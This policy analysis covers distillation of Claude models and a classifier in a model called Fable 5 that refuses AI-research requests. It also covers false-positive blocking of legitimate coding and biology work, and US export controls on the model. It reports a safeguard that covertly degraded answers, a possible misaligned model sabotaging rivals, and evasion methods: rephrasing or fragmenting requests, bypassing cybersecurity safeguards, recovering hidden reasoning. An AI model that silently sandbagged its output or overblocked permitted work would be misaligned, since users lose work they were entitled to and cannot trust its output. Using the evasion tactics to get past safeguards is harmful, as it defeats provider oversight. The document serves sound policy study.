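| Claude, Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | 26 |
| Claude, Z.ai, ten days in June | about 770,000 | 273 | 280 |
| Claude, Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 860 |

The figures for April 22 to June 5 come from Anthropic's letter to US lawmakers, reported by Lawfare. The averages are probably too low, since Anthropic banned some accounts partway through and others may have been idle on many days. Even so, an office worker who uses 200,000 tokens a day, at 10,000 tokens per exchange, has about 20 exchanges, so the average account in several of these campaigns looked no busier than an ordinary user.

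A cap on the whole laboratory would have more effect, if the provider could enforce it. A limit of one billion tokens a day would allow 100,000 exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Collecting DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges would then take four months instead of two weeks, and the laboratory would have no tokens left for anything else. By then, Anthropic would probably have released a better model. But Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If a tenth as many were enough, collecting them would take 12 days.

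Laboratories can also distil without using any allowance of their own. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own models' work and kept copies for training. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. This is the most awkward evidence for a provider because the traffic is ordinary use. A government could do the same with a national quota. In the example, collecting 1 percent of its workers' exchanges would give it 40 billion tokens of training material a day, more than Alibaba would have obtained on its busiest day if its exchanges had the same average length. The contract could forbid this, but the provider would have trouble detecting it.

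Making each exchange less useful for training may work better than reducing the number of exchanges. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which gives a model trained on its outputs less to learn from. Most users lose little because they want the answer. Summarising doesn't protect the answers themselves, and several developers found ways to recover hidden reasoning before Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences.

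### Will distillation narrow foreign access?

Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that developers can't earn back their research costs if a competitor can distil each new model within six months. He therefore expects developers to demand more proof of identity, offer less by default and attach geopolitical conditions to access. Well-vetted firms would keep full use of the API, while many foreign customers might get only chatbots and coding agents.

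The prediction about identity checks looks right so far. Anthropic added them, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI strengthened its sign-up controls after the July campaign. Some evidence also suggests that narrow access works. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use.

Providers may not gain much by restricting whole countries. In February Anthropic was already refusing to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so China's official quota was zero when Alibaba collected its 151 million exchanges. Most of the accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If Anthropic capped usage in those countries, it would lose legitimate customers, and the resellers could move elsewhere, including to the United States. Offering only a chatbot would not keep Chinese companies out either,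 because they buy thousands of individual Claude and ChatGPT accounts on black and grey markets, according to security experts cited by CyberScoop.

Leicht acknowledges that many people at frontier laboratories think better monitoring and usage rules would solve the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman called it "definitely a technical issue" in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Technical defences have had mixed results. Z.ai stopped trying to extract hacking skills from Fable after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, but its staff moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second group. These defences seem to make distillation slower and more expensive, which may be enough to protect a developer's revenue even if some copying continues.

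According to Axios, the White House has so far treated small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development, and industrial-scale distillation through fraud or breach of contract as theft. A provider could apply the same distinction in a restricted tier. For example, it could permit an allied hospital to train a small specialised model on its outputs, up to a set volume. A strict cap without such an exception would block this legitimate use.

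Leicht also gives limited computing power as a reason for narrower access. Serving a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, so every token for a foreign customer uses chips that could serve an American one. Leicht suggests that Washington might eventually give American firms first claim on tokens. Providers would then ration foreign use to save chips, whether or not distillation remained a concern. They would probably favour the highest-paying customers, and a well-funded AI laboratory can usually outbid a clinic.

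## Can a model refuse AI research and still help with other coding?

Instead of capping all usage, a provider could use a classifier to refuse only requests that would help someone build AI, such as requests for training code. The recipient could then use the newest model as much as it liked for everything else. This would avoid many of the identity problems that weaken usage caps, because the classifier would check every request regardless of who sent it or how many accounts they used.

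Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with a block on AI research, on June 9, 2026. The block applied to all general users, including Americans, and was separate from the export controls that the US government imposed on the model three days later. It is still a useful guide to how a restricted tier for foreigners would work, partly because Anthropic's first version went badly wrong.

### What the block covers

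Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. Anthropic added classifiers to make Fable fit for general release. According to Anthropic's system card, the classifiers respond to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work that would accelerate frontier AI development.

Anthropic added the block on AI development because it was worried about other companies. In February, it had written that it might end up "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" that posed risks similar to those of its own systems, perhaps without comparable safeguards. It was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract does little to restrain a developer who is willing to break it, while a classifier applies to that developer too.

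In June Anthropic gave three examples of work it wanted to block: pretraining pipelines, which feed vast amounts of text to a new model in the first and usually most expensive stage of training; distributed training infrastructure, which lets thousands of chips train one model together; and accelerator design, which is the design of the chips themselves. Anthropic's customer help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, now leaves out pretraining pipelines and adds kernels for "certain non-standard chips". Kernels are small programs that do a model's basic arithmetic on a particular chip. Both lists only give examples, so Anthropic may still block work on pretraining pipelines. Anthropic does not name the chips, but a rule like this could matter a great deal to Chinese laboratories, which need new kernels when they replace American chips with domestic ones.

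Anthropic wrote that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research, so a bank training a fraud detector or a university adapting an open-weight model should notice no difference. In METR's pilot on a fixed research task, Fable gave substantial help with a real piece of AI research. If METR used the generally available version, Fable gave that help despite the classifiers.

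### The hidden version

At first, the block had Fable answer these requests itself, but less effectively, instead of refusing them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card of June 9, in which Anthropic described this approach, said that users would not see any sign of it, and named three methods. Prompt modification changes the request before the model reads it, for example by adding an instruction. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, which a provider could switch on only for flagged requests.

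Anthropic expected the block to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations used Claude no more than the average customer, the block would have weakened the answers to about 30 percent of their requests, or about 3 percent if they used it ten times as much. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes another line from the original text, "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests", which is hard to reconcile with deliberately making the answers worse.

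The policy drew immediate criticism. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic as well as open-source researchers who usually don't. Nathan Lambert, who had recently led work on open models at the research institute AI2, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was using its top model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He thought the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, expected the policy to hurt medical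 researchers, because work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease can also require new AI.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic had every right to use its cybersecurity and biology classifiers, which notified users when they fired, even if the classifiers were frustrating. But Lambert called a model that became less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI", and argued that hiding only this safeguard made it look like a way to protect Anthropic's market position. Lambert asked why Anthropic had not openly used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests.

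Anthropic's system card considers the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other well-resourced AI developers. A laboratory that received subtly bad training code from Fable would have had no way to tell whether a safeguard or a misaligned model was responsible.

By the next day, Anthropic had told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. In a longer statement, which appears in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that flagged requests would now fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and that users would see this every time. It revised the system card on June 11.

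This gave Lambert the open classifier he wanted, but it did not resolve Howard's objection, because a visible block keeps rivals away from Anthropic's best model just as a hidden one does. Willison would have preferred no block on AI development at all. The block also fits Anthropic's stated reason only loosely. The company says it worries about developers without matching safeguards, but the classifier assesses only the content of a request, so it treats a laboratory with excellent safeguards the same as a reckless one. In biology, Anthropic makes exceptions for organisations it has vetted. A similar exception for careful AI developers would fit the safety argument better, although it would help Anthropic's competitors. A government that openly wanted to hold back rival models would avoid this mismatch, because it would not need to present the block as a safety measure.

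### From a flagged request to a bill

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the documentation for developers, set out the mechanism as it stood in late November 2026. For a customer who uses the API, it works like this:

1. The customer's program sends a request to Fable, and the classifiers check it. They also check everything else that the model reads, including files and search results.
2. If a classifier fires, Fable stops. This can happen before the answer begins or partway through it.
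3. The API returns a normal response, not an error message, with a code that marks it as a refusal and usually a category. The category for AI development is "frontier_llm", which covers requests that could help to develop competing AI models.
4. If the customer has turned on fallback, the API sends the same request to a weaker Claude model and names that model in the response. If not, the customer receives only the refusal.
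5. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the weaker model if they also have fallback turned on.

After one flag, an agent's job may continue on the weaker model for many steps, even if those steps have nothing to do with AI research. An agent that starts other agents must also set up fallback for each of them, or a refusal could stop part of the job.

Anthropic charges Fable's normal rates for a "frontier_llm" refusal, even when Fable has produced no output, and charges separately for the fallback model's answer. It says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards. A cybersecurity refusal is free if it comes before any output. The charge for "frontier_llm" refusals is unlikely to deter a laboratory. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a thousand refused requests of 5,000 tokens each cost $50.

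In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request switches the conversation to an Opus model by default. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model gave the answer. The conversation stays on an Opus model until the user switches back. After that, it may switch again if it still contains the flagged message. If the user turns automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

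In June, Anthropic named Opus 4.8 as the fallback model for AI development requests. Its help page now lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity, but lists none for AI development. The API chooses the recommended fallback for each category, and if a category has none, the refusal stands.

It is less clear whether the block covers Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The developer documentation refers to "Claude Fable models" but names only Fable 5 and 5.1. The introduction to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions only cybersecurity and biology safeguards. The block probably still applies, since the newer model would be more useful to a competitor and Anthropic's commercial terms still restrict the development of competing models, but neither source confirms it.

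### What do ordinary users lose?

If all requests were equally valuable, losing 0.03 percent of traffic would leave K at 0.9997. Even if each affected request were worth a hundred times the average, K would be 0.97. But these figures are for the hidden version of the safeguard, and Anthropic warned in June that users might see more false positives once it became visible.

False positives are hard to avoid when a classifier is meant to detect something rare. Suppose 3 in every 10,000 requests concern frontier AI development, and a classifier catches all of them but also flags one in every thousand of the rest. For every 10,000 requests, it would flag about 13, and about 10 of those would be mistakes. Anthropic says that, as of September, AI development was among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. It gave no number, and a low rate across all traffic could still mean that most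 flags are wrong. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the general problem of making a classifier catch what it should and ignore the rest while people try to evade it.

In the example, the ten mistakes would hardly change K for a whole country, but they would mostly affect people who build AI for other purposes, such as the medical researchers Neyshabur had in mind. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can set off the classifier. The complaints in June don't show how often this happens. Lambert and Neyshabur were objecting to the hidden version, under which nobody could tell whether Fable had weakened a particular answer. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", but he was talking about all the safeguards together.

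Independent tests of Fable 5 show what broader blocking does. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collected results from several groups.

| Test | Share of tasks blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | About 8 percent | 64.9 including Opus 4.8's answers, still first |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9 percent | 53 percent, the highest score then recorded |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35 percent | 22.8 percent on tasks that Fable did alone, 22.0 percent overall |
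| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | At least 38 percent | 93.2 percent with fallback, 55.6 percent if refusals count as failures |

The 38 percent is the difference between the two GPQA Diamond scores, since Opus 4.8 must have supplied at least that many correct answers.

Most of these blocks concerned biology and cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis saw them mainly on science questions, and Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, the safeguards flagged science tasks as "cybersecurity or biology". These results are evidence about broad classifiers, not about the much narrower block on AI development.

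They also show that a fallback can keep K high even when a model refuses a third of a test. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 4.8 alone passed 15.8 percent of tasks. If Opus 4.8 stands in for the outside option and the blocked tasks were no harder than the others, an unblocked Fable would have added 7 points to that score. The blocked one added 6.2, which gives a K of 0.89. If Fable's whole advantage disappeared on the 35 percent of tasks it refused, K would be 0.65.

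Some industries lose much more than the average. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research and drug development, so a pharmaceutical company would get little from the tier. A provider that copied all of Fable's safeguards would be a bad choice for a state that wanted frontier AI mainly for its drug industry.

The cybersecurity classifier seems to hinder ordinary programmers more than the block on AI development does. When Fable 5 returned to general sale in July, Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes this gap, on tasks unrelated to security, to the cybersecurity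 safeguards. Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

A provider concerned only with rival AI development could leave the cybersecurity classifier out of its tier, which would spare programmers most of this trouble. But foreign users would then get a model with dangerous hacking abilities, which few governments would accept.

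### How much research could a narrow block prevent?

The table gives S for two sizes of block and two fallback models, using the laboratory from the worked example for judging a tier. That laboratory codes three times as fast with full access and 1.25 times as fast with an open-weight model. The table assumes that the block catches every request in its category.

| Share of coding work blocked | Fallback no better than the open-weight model | Fallback doubles coding speed |
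|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 80 percent | 0.84 | 0.35 |

A capable fallback model helps users whose requests are blocked by mistake, but it also gives a rival much of the help the block was meant to withhold. In CAISI's private coding test, Opus 4.8 scored about halfway between the open-weight GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview. A laboratory that fell back to Opus 4.8 in June would have kept perhaps half of the frontier model's advantage over the open-weight one on the blocked work.

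By December, offering Opus 4.8 as a fallback was no longer much of a concession to laboratories. On Raschka's index, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of every closed model released before Fable 5.1, including Opus 4.8. A laboratory willing to use Kimi would send its blocked work there, so the middle column of the table would apply. A fixed fallback becomes less useful to laboratories as open-weight models improve. If the provider upgrades the fallback to keep ordinary users happy, it gives some of the uplift back to laboratories.

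The table counts all coding work as equally important to research. A narrow block could hinder research more than its share of traffic suggests, because Anthropic's list includes distributed training software and kernels. These determine how much work a laboratory gets out of each chip, which matters most where chips are scarce.

In the earlier case, a laboratory spends 80 percent of its time waiting and does research 1.67 times as fast with full access, mostly because its experiments finish sooner. If the block removes only the help that makes experiments faster, research speed falls to 1.15, compared with 1.04 for an open-weight model that gives no such help. S is then 0.82, although the laboratory can still use the best model for all its other coding. If an open-weight model could make experiments 1.2 times as fast, the laboratory would use it for the blocked work and S would be 0.66.

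With K at 0.97 or more, such a block would have a sum of about 1.6 to 1.8, close to the perfect score of 2. The speeds are invented, but the reasoning explains how a safeguard that affects very few requests could still hold back a competitor, though only if those requests made a large difference to research and the competitor could not get the same help elsewhere.

No published measurement shows how much Anthropic's block slowed any developer. The 0.03 percent figure estimates the share of requests the hidden version would affect, and a blocked request might have delayed a laboratory by a minute or a week. Anthropic's report that Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure between May and July shows that competitors want this kind of help, but not whether they were using Fable or whether the block on it stopped them.

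METR's fixed-task design could fill this gap if engineers were asked to improve distributed training software. The evaluator would have to let them rephrase blocked requests, since engineers at a laboratory would do the same.

### Would hidden weakening work better?

Anthropic said it hid the first version so that it could ship the safeguard quickly and aim it more narrowly, with very few false positives. A visible safeguard would have taken longer, it said, because it has to be robust to people probing it.

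Probing works because users can learn from each refusal. An engineer can remove a word or split a job into smaller requests, then see whether Fable accepts the new version. Others in the laboratory can then copy whatever works. Much of the software for training large models also resembles software for other purposes. A weather service, for instance, has to make thousands of chips exchange data during a simulation, and an engineer could describe a training problem as a simulation problem.

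This is harder when an agent works directly on a laboratory's code, because the classifiers also check the files it reads. The laboratory would have to remove revealing names and comments, or give the agent small fragments without the rest of the project and then put the results back together. Like the handovers under an autonomy limit, this takes skilled people's time. But checking files can also cause false positives if a harmless job involves a folder with papers on model training.

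Visible refusals help the provider as well. Anthropic requires Fable's users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, so a laboratory that tests hundreds of phrasings leaves a record. Anthropic can use that record to improve the classifier or close the laboratory's account.

A hidden safeguard would be harder to probe, but a large laboratory could still detect it. It could give Fable a set of training problems described plainly and a similar set in disguise, then compare the results. If the safeguard cut the success rate from 80 to 60 percent, the laboratory would need about 80 tasks of each kind to have a good chance of noticing, which is a small effort for a frontier developer. Academics and start-ups, the users who matter least to the provider, would be less likely to run such a test, so secrecy would work best against them.

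Until it is detected, hidden weakening could do more damage than a refusal. A laboratory that is refused can turn to its outside option, while one that receives a plausible but poor answer may use it and waste weeks of computing time. Its research could then go more slowly than with no access, which would push S above 1. A provider that wanted only to slow a rival might like this, but the same thing could happen to a hospital whose request the system had flagged by mistake, and K could then be negative for that hospital.

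Hidden weakening also affects users whose requests are never weakened, because they can't be sure that theirs weren't. If one customer in fifty trusted Fable less and lost a tenth of its value through extra checking, the total loss would be 0.2 percent of Fable's value across all customers. That is about seven times the share of traffic that Anthropic expected to affect. A foreign government would have even more reason to suspect that a bad answer was deliberate.

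Users may still suspect that a model has been weakened when its safeguard is visible, but outsiders can check whether they are right. After Fable 5 came back in July, many users believed that Anthropic had made the model worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group showed within a day that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Providers should still make the switch obvious. Early testers who used Claude Code had to search its logs for the change of model because the answer did not show it.

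Open refusal therefore seems the better choice for a restricted tier. It needs a wider classifier and ongoing work to deal with evasion, but a recipient can see when the model refuses and use something else for those tasks. A provider could also publish the blocked categories and let the recipient appeal, which it can't do if the block is secret.

### Could a blocked laboratory use another company's model?

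Anthropic's block can slow a laboratory only to the extent that the laboratory cannot get comparable models for the same work. If OpenAI and Google did not screen for AI development, a laboratory could use Fable for its ordinary code and one of their models for its training infrastructure, and S would fall towards zero. Measures against distillation would not prevent this, because they do not stop an engineer from asking for help with a training cluster. Z.ai similarly switched models after Fable's safeguards spoiled its attempt at distillation.

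Suppose a government required the same block from every company it controls, and the companies refused blocked requests openly and kept their classifiers up to date. For a rival with large laboratories, a reasonable guess is that a block as narrow as Anthropic's would have an S of 0.1 to 0.6 and a K of 0.97 or more. The range for S is wide because nobody has measured how much research depends on the blocked work or how often a determined laboratory would get past the block. For a small laboratory that mostly adapts open-weight models, S would probably be below 0.2, since Anthropic does not aim to block that kind of work.

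The government could also order a wider block covering most machine learning. This might raise S to between 0.4 and 0.8, but K could fall to between 0.8 and 0.95, because banks, manufacturers and hospitals train models too. These customers would be the most likely to trigger the block by accident, because they would have no reason to learn how to avoid it.

Neither version would stop a laboratory from distilling the model's answers to ordinary questions, so the provider would still need usage limits or customer checks.

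## What happened when models were restricted by nationality?

Anthropic's block on AI research depends on the request, not the user. In June 2026, however, the US government restricted access to the same model by nationality for 18 days. These controls are the closest thing so far to a test of withholding a frontier model from foreigners, although the government's stated concern was hacking, not AI research.

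### The order of June 12

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic three days after it began selling Fable 5. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he told the company to get a licence from the Commerce Department before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

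The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which is called a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign national" in the order meant anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, plus any entity incorporated outside the United States. Anthropic noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered its own foreign employees.

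The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. By midnight Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer. It kept selling its older models, so both American and foreign customers went back to Opus 4.8 or to a competitor.

### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An online service usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, none of which shows citizenship. The order barred a French engineer on a temporary visa in Texas but not an American living in Paris. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have needed to see passports, and also immigration papers for foreigners in the United States.

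Business accounts would have been harder to check. A bank that uses the API is one customer, but its programs may send requests on behalf of thousands of employees or members of the public. Anthropic would have had to rely on the bank to check them all.

Anthropic could have guessed nationality from location, but guessing risked criminal penalties. The company described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A filter that was 99 percent accurate would still have misclassified a million people for every 100 million users.

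R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as goods with serial numbers that inspectors can trace. That seems too strong for a hosted model, because every request passes through the provider's servers. Anthropic stopped all requests within hours, but it had no way to sort users by nationality. A provider that had checked its customers in advance could have sorted them better, though the checks that would support a usage cap identify companies, not each user's nationality.

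A nationality rule can also slow the provider's own research. An American AI company that followed the June order exactly would have had to keep its foreign scientists from using its best models, while its American staff could continue to use them. This may have been the order's most direct effect on AI research.

### A fear of hacking

Lutnick justified the order by citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

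Anthropic repeated the test with other models, and all of those it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Barring foreigners from Fable therefore did not deny them this particular skill, because they already had access to other models that were as good at it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. But the comparison was Anthropic's own, and officials may have feared that whoever had found one way around the safeguards would find a more dangerous one.

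The government gave its fullest public defence in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified to a House committee (S&P Global, 2026). Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm it and said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, a separate part of Commerce that tests models. Commerce has not published an evaluation that would let outsiders judge whether Fable posed a greater risk than the models that stayed on sale.

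The June controls provide very little evidence about research uplift. Foreign laboratories had used Fable for three days before they lost access, too short a time to build their work around it, and the model already declined some frontier AI work for all users. Nobody measured how the 18 days without access affected their research. The controls are much better evidence about enforcement and how allies react.

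### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, a second letter exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos but major questions remain*. A Reuters source quoted by Fatimah (2026) in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* said the list covered more than 100 American companies and institutions, many of them large. The exemption applied only to Mythos 5.

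This made the rule enforceable, because Anthropic now only had to know whether an organisation was on the list, not the nationality of each user. Anthropic began restoring access at once. Employees of listed companies, including Chinese citizens, could now use Mythos 5, but employees of unlisted companies could not, even if they were American.

On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to general sale the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about new ways around its safeguards, and computing power for official testing.

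In the final paragraph of the June 30 letter, quoted by Spencer Fane, the Commerce Department reserves the right to reconsider "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement" if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Lutnick set out no criteria for that decision and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

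A foreign hospital that buys Claude today is therefore in much the same legal position as it was on June 11. It has full access but could lose it in an evening because of a dispute it is not part of. Spencer Fane advises customers' lawyers to draft contracts that cover this possibility, including who pays and how fast the supplier must offer a substitute.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Kessler told the committee that such a letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This makes the letter faster to issue but subjects it to less scrutiny. On June 18, members of Congress asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026)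 whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology.

According to the Harvard essay, it is doubtful that existing law covers hosted models. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Fable users send and receive text but never see the weights. Giving someone the weights would probably count as a release.

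Commerce could answer that distillation blurs this line. In reply, the essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. Engineers can reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, but the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Rozenshtein also suggests that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. That theory would fit a block on certain answers better than it fits the June order, which restricted two whole models.

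The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. If the essay is right, the government can control who receives a model's weights, but it would need a new law or the companies' cooperation to decide which foreigners may use a hosted model. That limit would apply to any restricted tier Washington might want to impose on hosted models.

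### Approving customers one by one

The White House had been getting that cooperation since the spring. ORF Middle East reports that the White House blocked Anthropic's plan to widen access to the first Mythos model from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing power. It objected to the number of users, not explicitly to foreigners, but no non-American company had yet been publicly named as a member of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared the model. Singapore's government told its parliament in May that it had no direct access and could not assume it would always get new models early. In early June, days before the export controls, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

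In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that OpenAI executives said they could not share how the White House was deciding, and that they expected to add some international partners the following week. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company called the limit a short-term step that should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported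 safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

When CNBC reported in July that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists would now need explicit approval, a White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily, according to Constantin. The June order gives reason to doubt that participation is voluntary, because any company asked for a list now knows what Commerce can do.

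A list of approved organisations avoids the problem that made the nationality rule fail. But while officials can review 100 names in a week, they could not review every clinic, shop and software firm in an allied country. The method therefore suits a small tier for a dangerous tool much better than a tier meant to support a whole economy.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

The European Union had to negotiate with both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI offered it a cyber model in May, while Anthropic was still under pressure to provide Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Around the start of June, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the two sides had not yet agreed on how to secure the model, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The export controls then prevented Anthropic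 from providing it, and the EU used GPT-5.5-Cyber instead for the rest of the summer.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after the model's release and five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos. ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its September 3 release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission had by then gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for the most capable models, but it has not said whether this influenced Anthropic.

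By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA does not have the newer version. An insider told Techzine that Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test Mythos, had not received it either. Slow negotiations and a change of policy in Washington left ENISA with a three-month delay and a model one version behind, which is close to the delayed tier a provider might design on purpose.

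Such a delay harms a security agency more than it would harm most users. Early access is meant to let the agency find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar model, and a tool that arrives three months late leaves less time for repairs. The EU reduced the harm by turning to another company, OpenAI. That works only while a restriction covers a single company's model, and the US government has as much power over OpenAI as it has over Anthropic.

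### Country tiers without a country rule

OpenAI and other companies restricted access by country well before the government did. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and stopped serving companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in a country it does not support, such as China. The rule applies wherever the subsidiary operates.

An ownership rule suits the purpose of a restricted tier better than a nationality rule, because rival laboratories are organisations and a provider can check an organisation once, when it opens an account. Under Anthropic's ownership rule, a Chinese engineer at a French bank can still use Claude, but an American engineer at a Chinese subsidiary cannot. Companies can evade the rule by concealing their identity, as MiniMax did with a shell company and Alibaba did with thousands of accounts in 2026.

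Together, the companies' own rules and the government's approvals had produced something like a ladder by September. For Anthropic's models it looked like this:

| Customer | Best model available in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Approved US organisations | Mythos 5.1 |
| Some vetted foreign bodies, such as ENISA | Mythos 5 |
| The public in supported countries, including the United States | Fable 5.1 |
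| Companies in China, or majority-owned from there | None, officially |

Most Americans had the same level of access as customers in the United Arab Emirates, which tbreak found on Anthropic's list of supported countries. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for approved cybersecurity and life-sciences work. A foreign software firm without Mythos therefore lost little that it would use every day. In November, Anthropic offered the next version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

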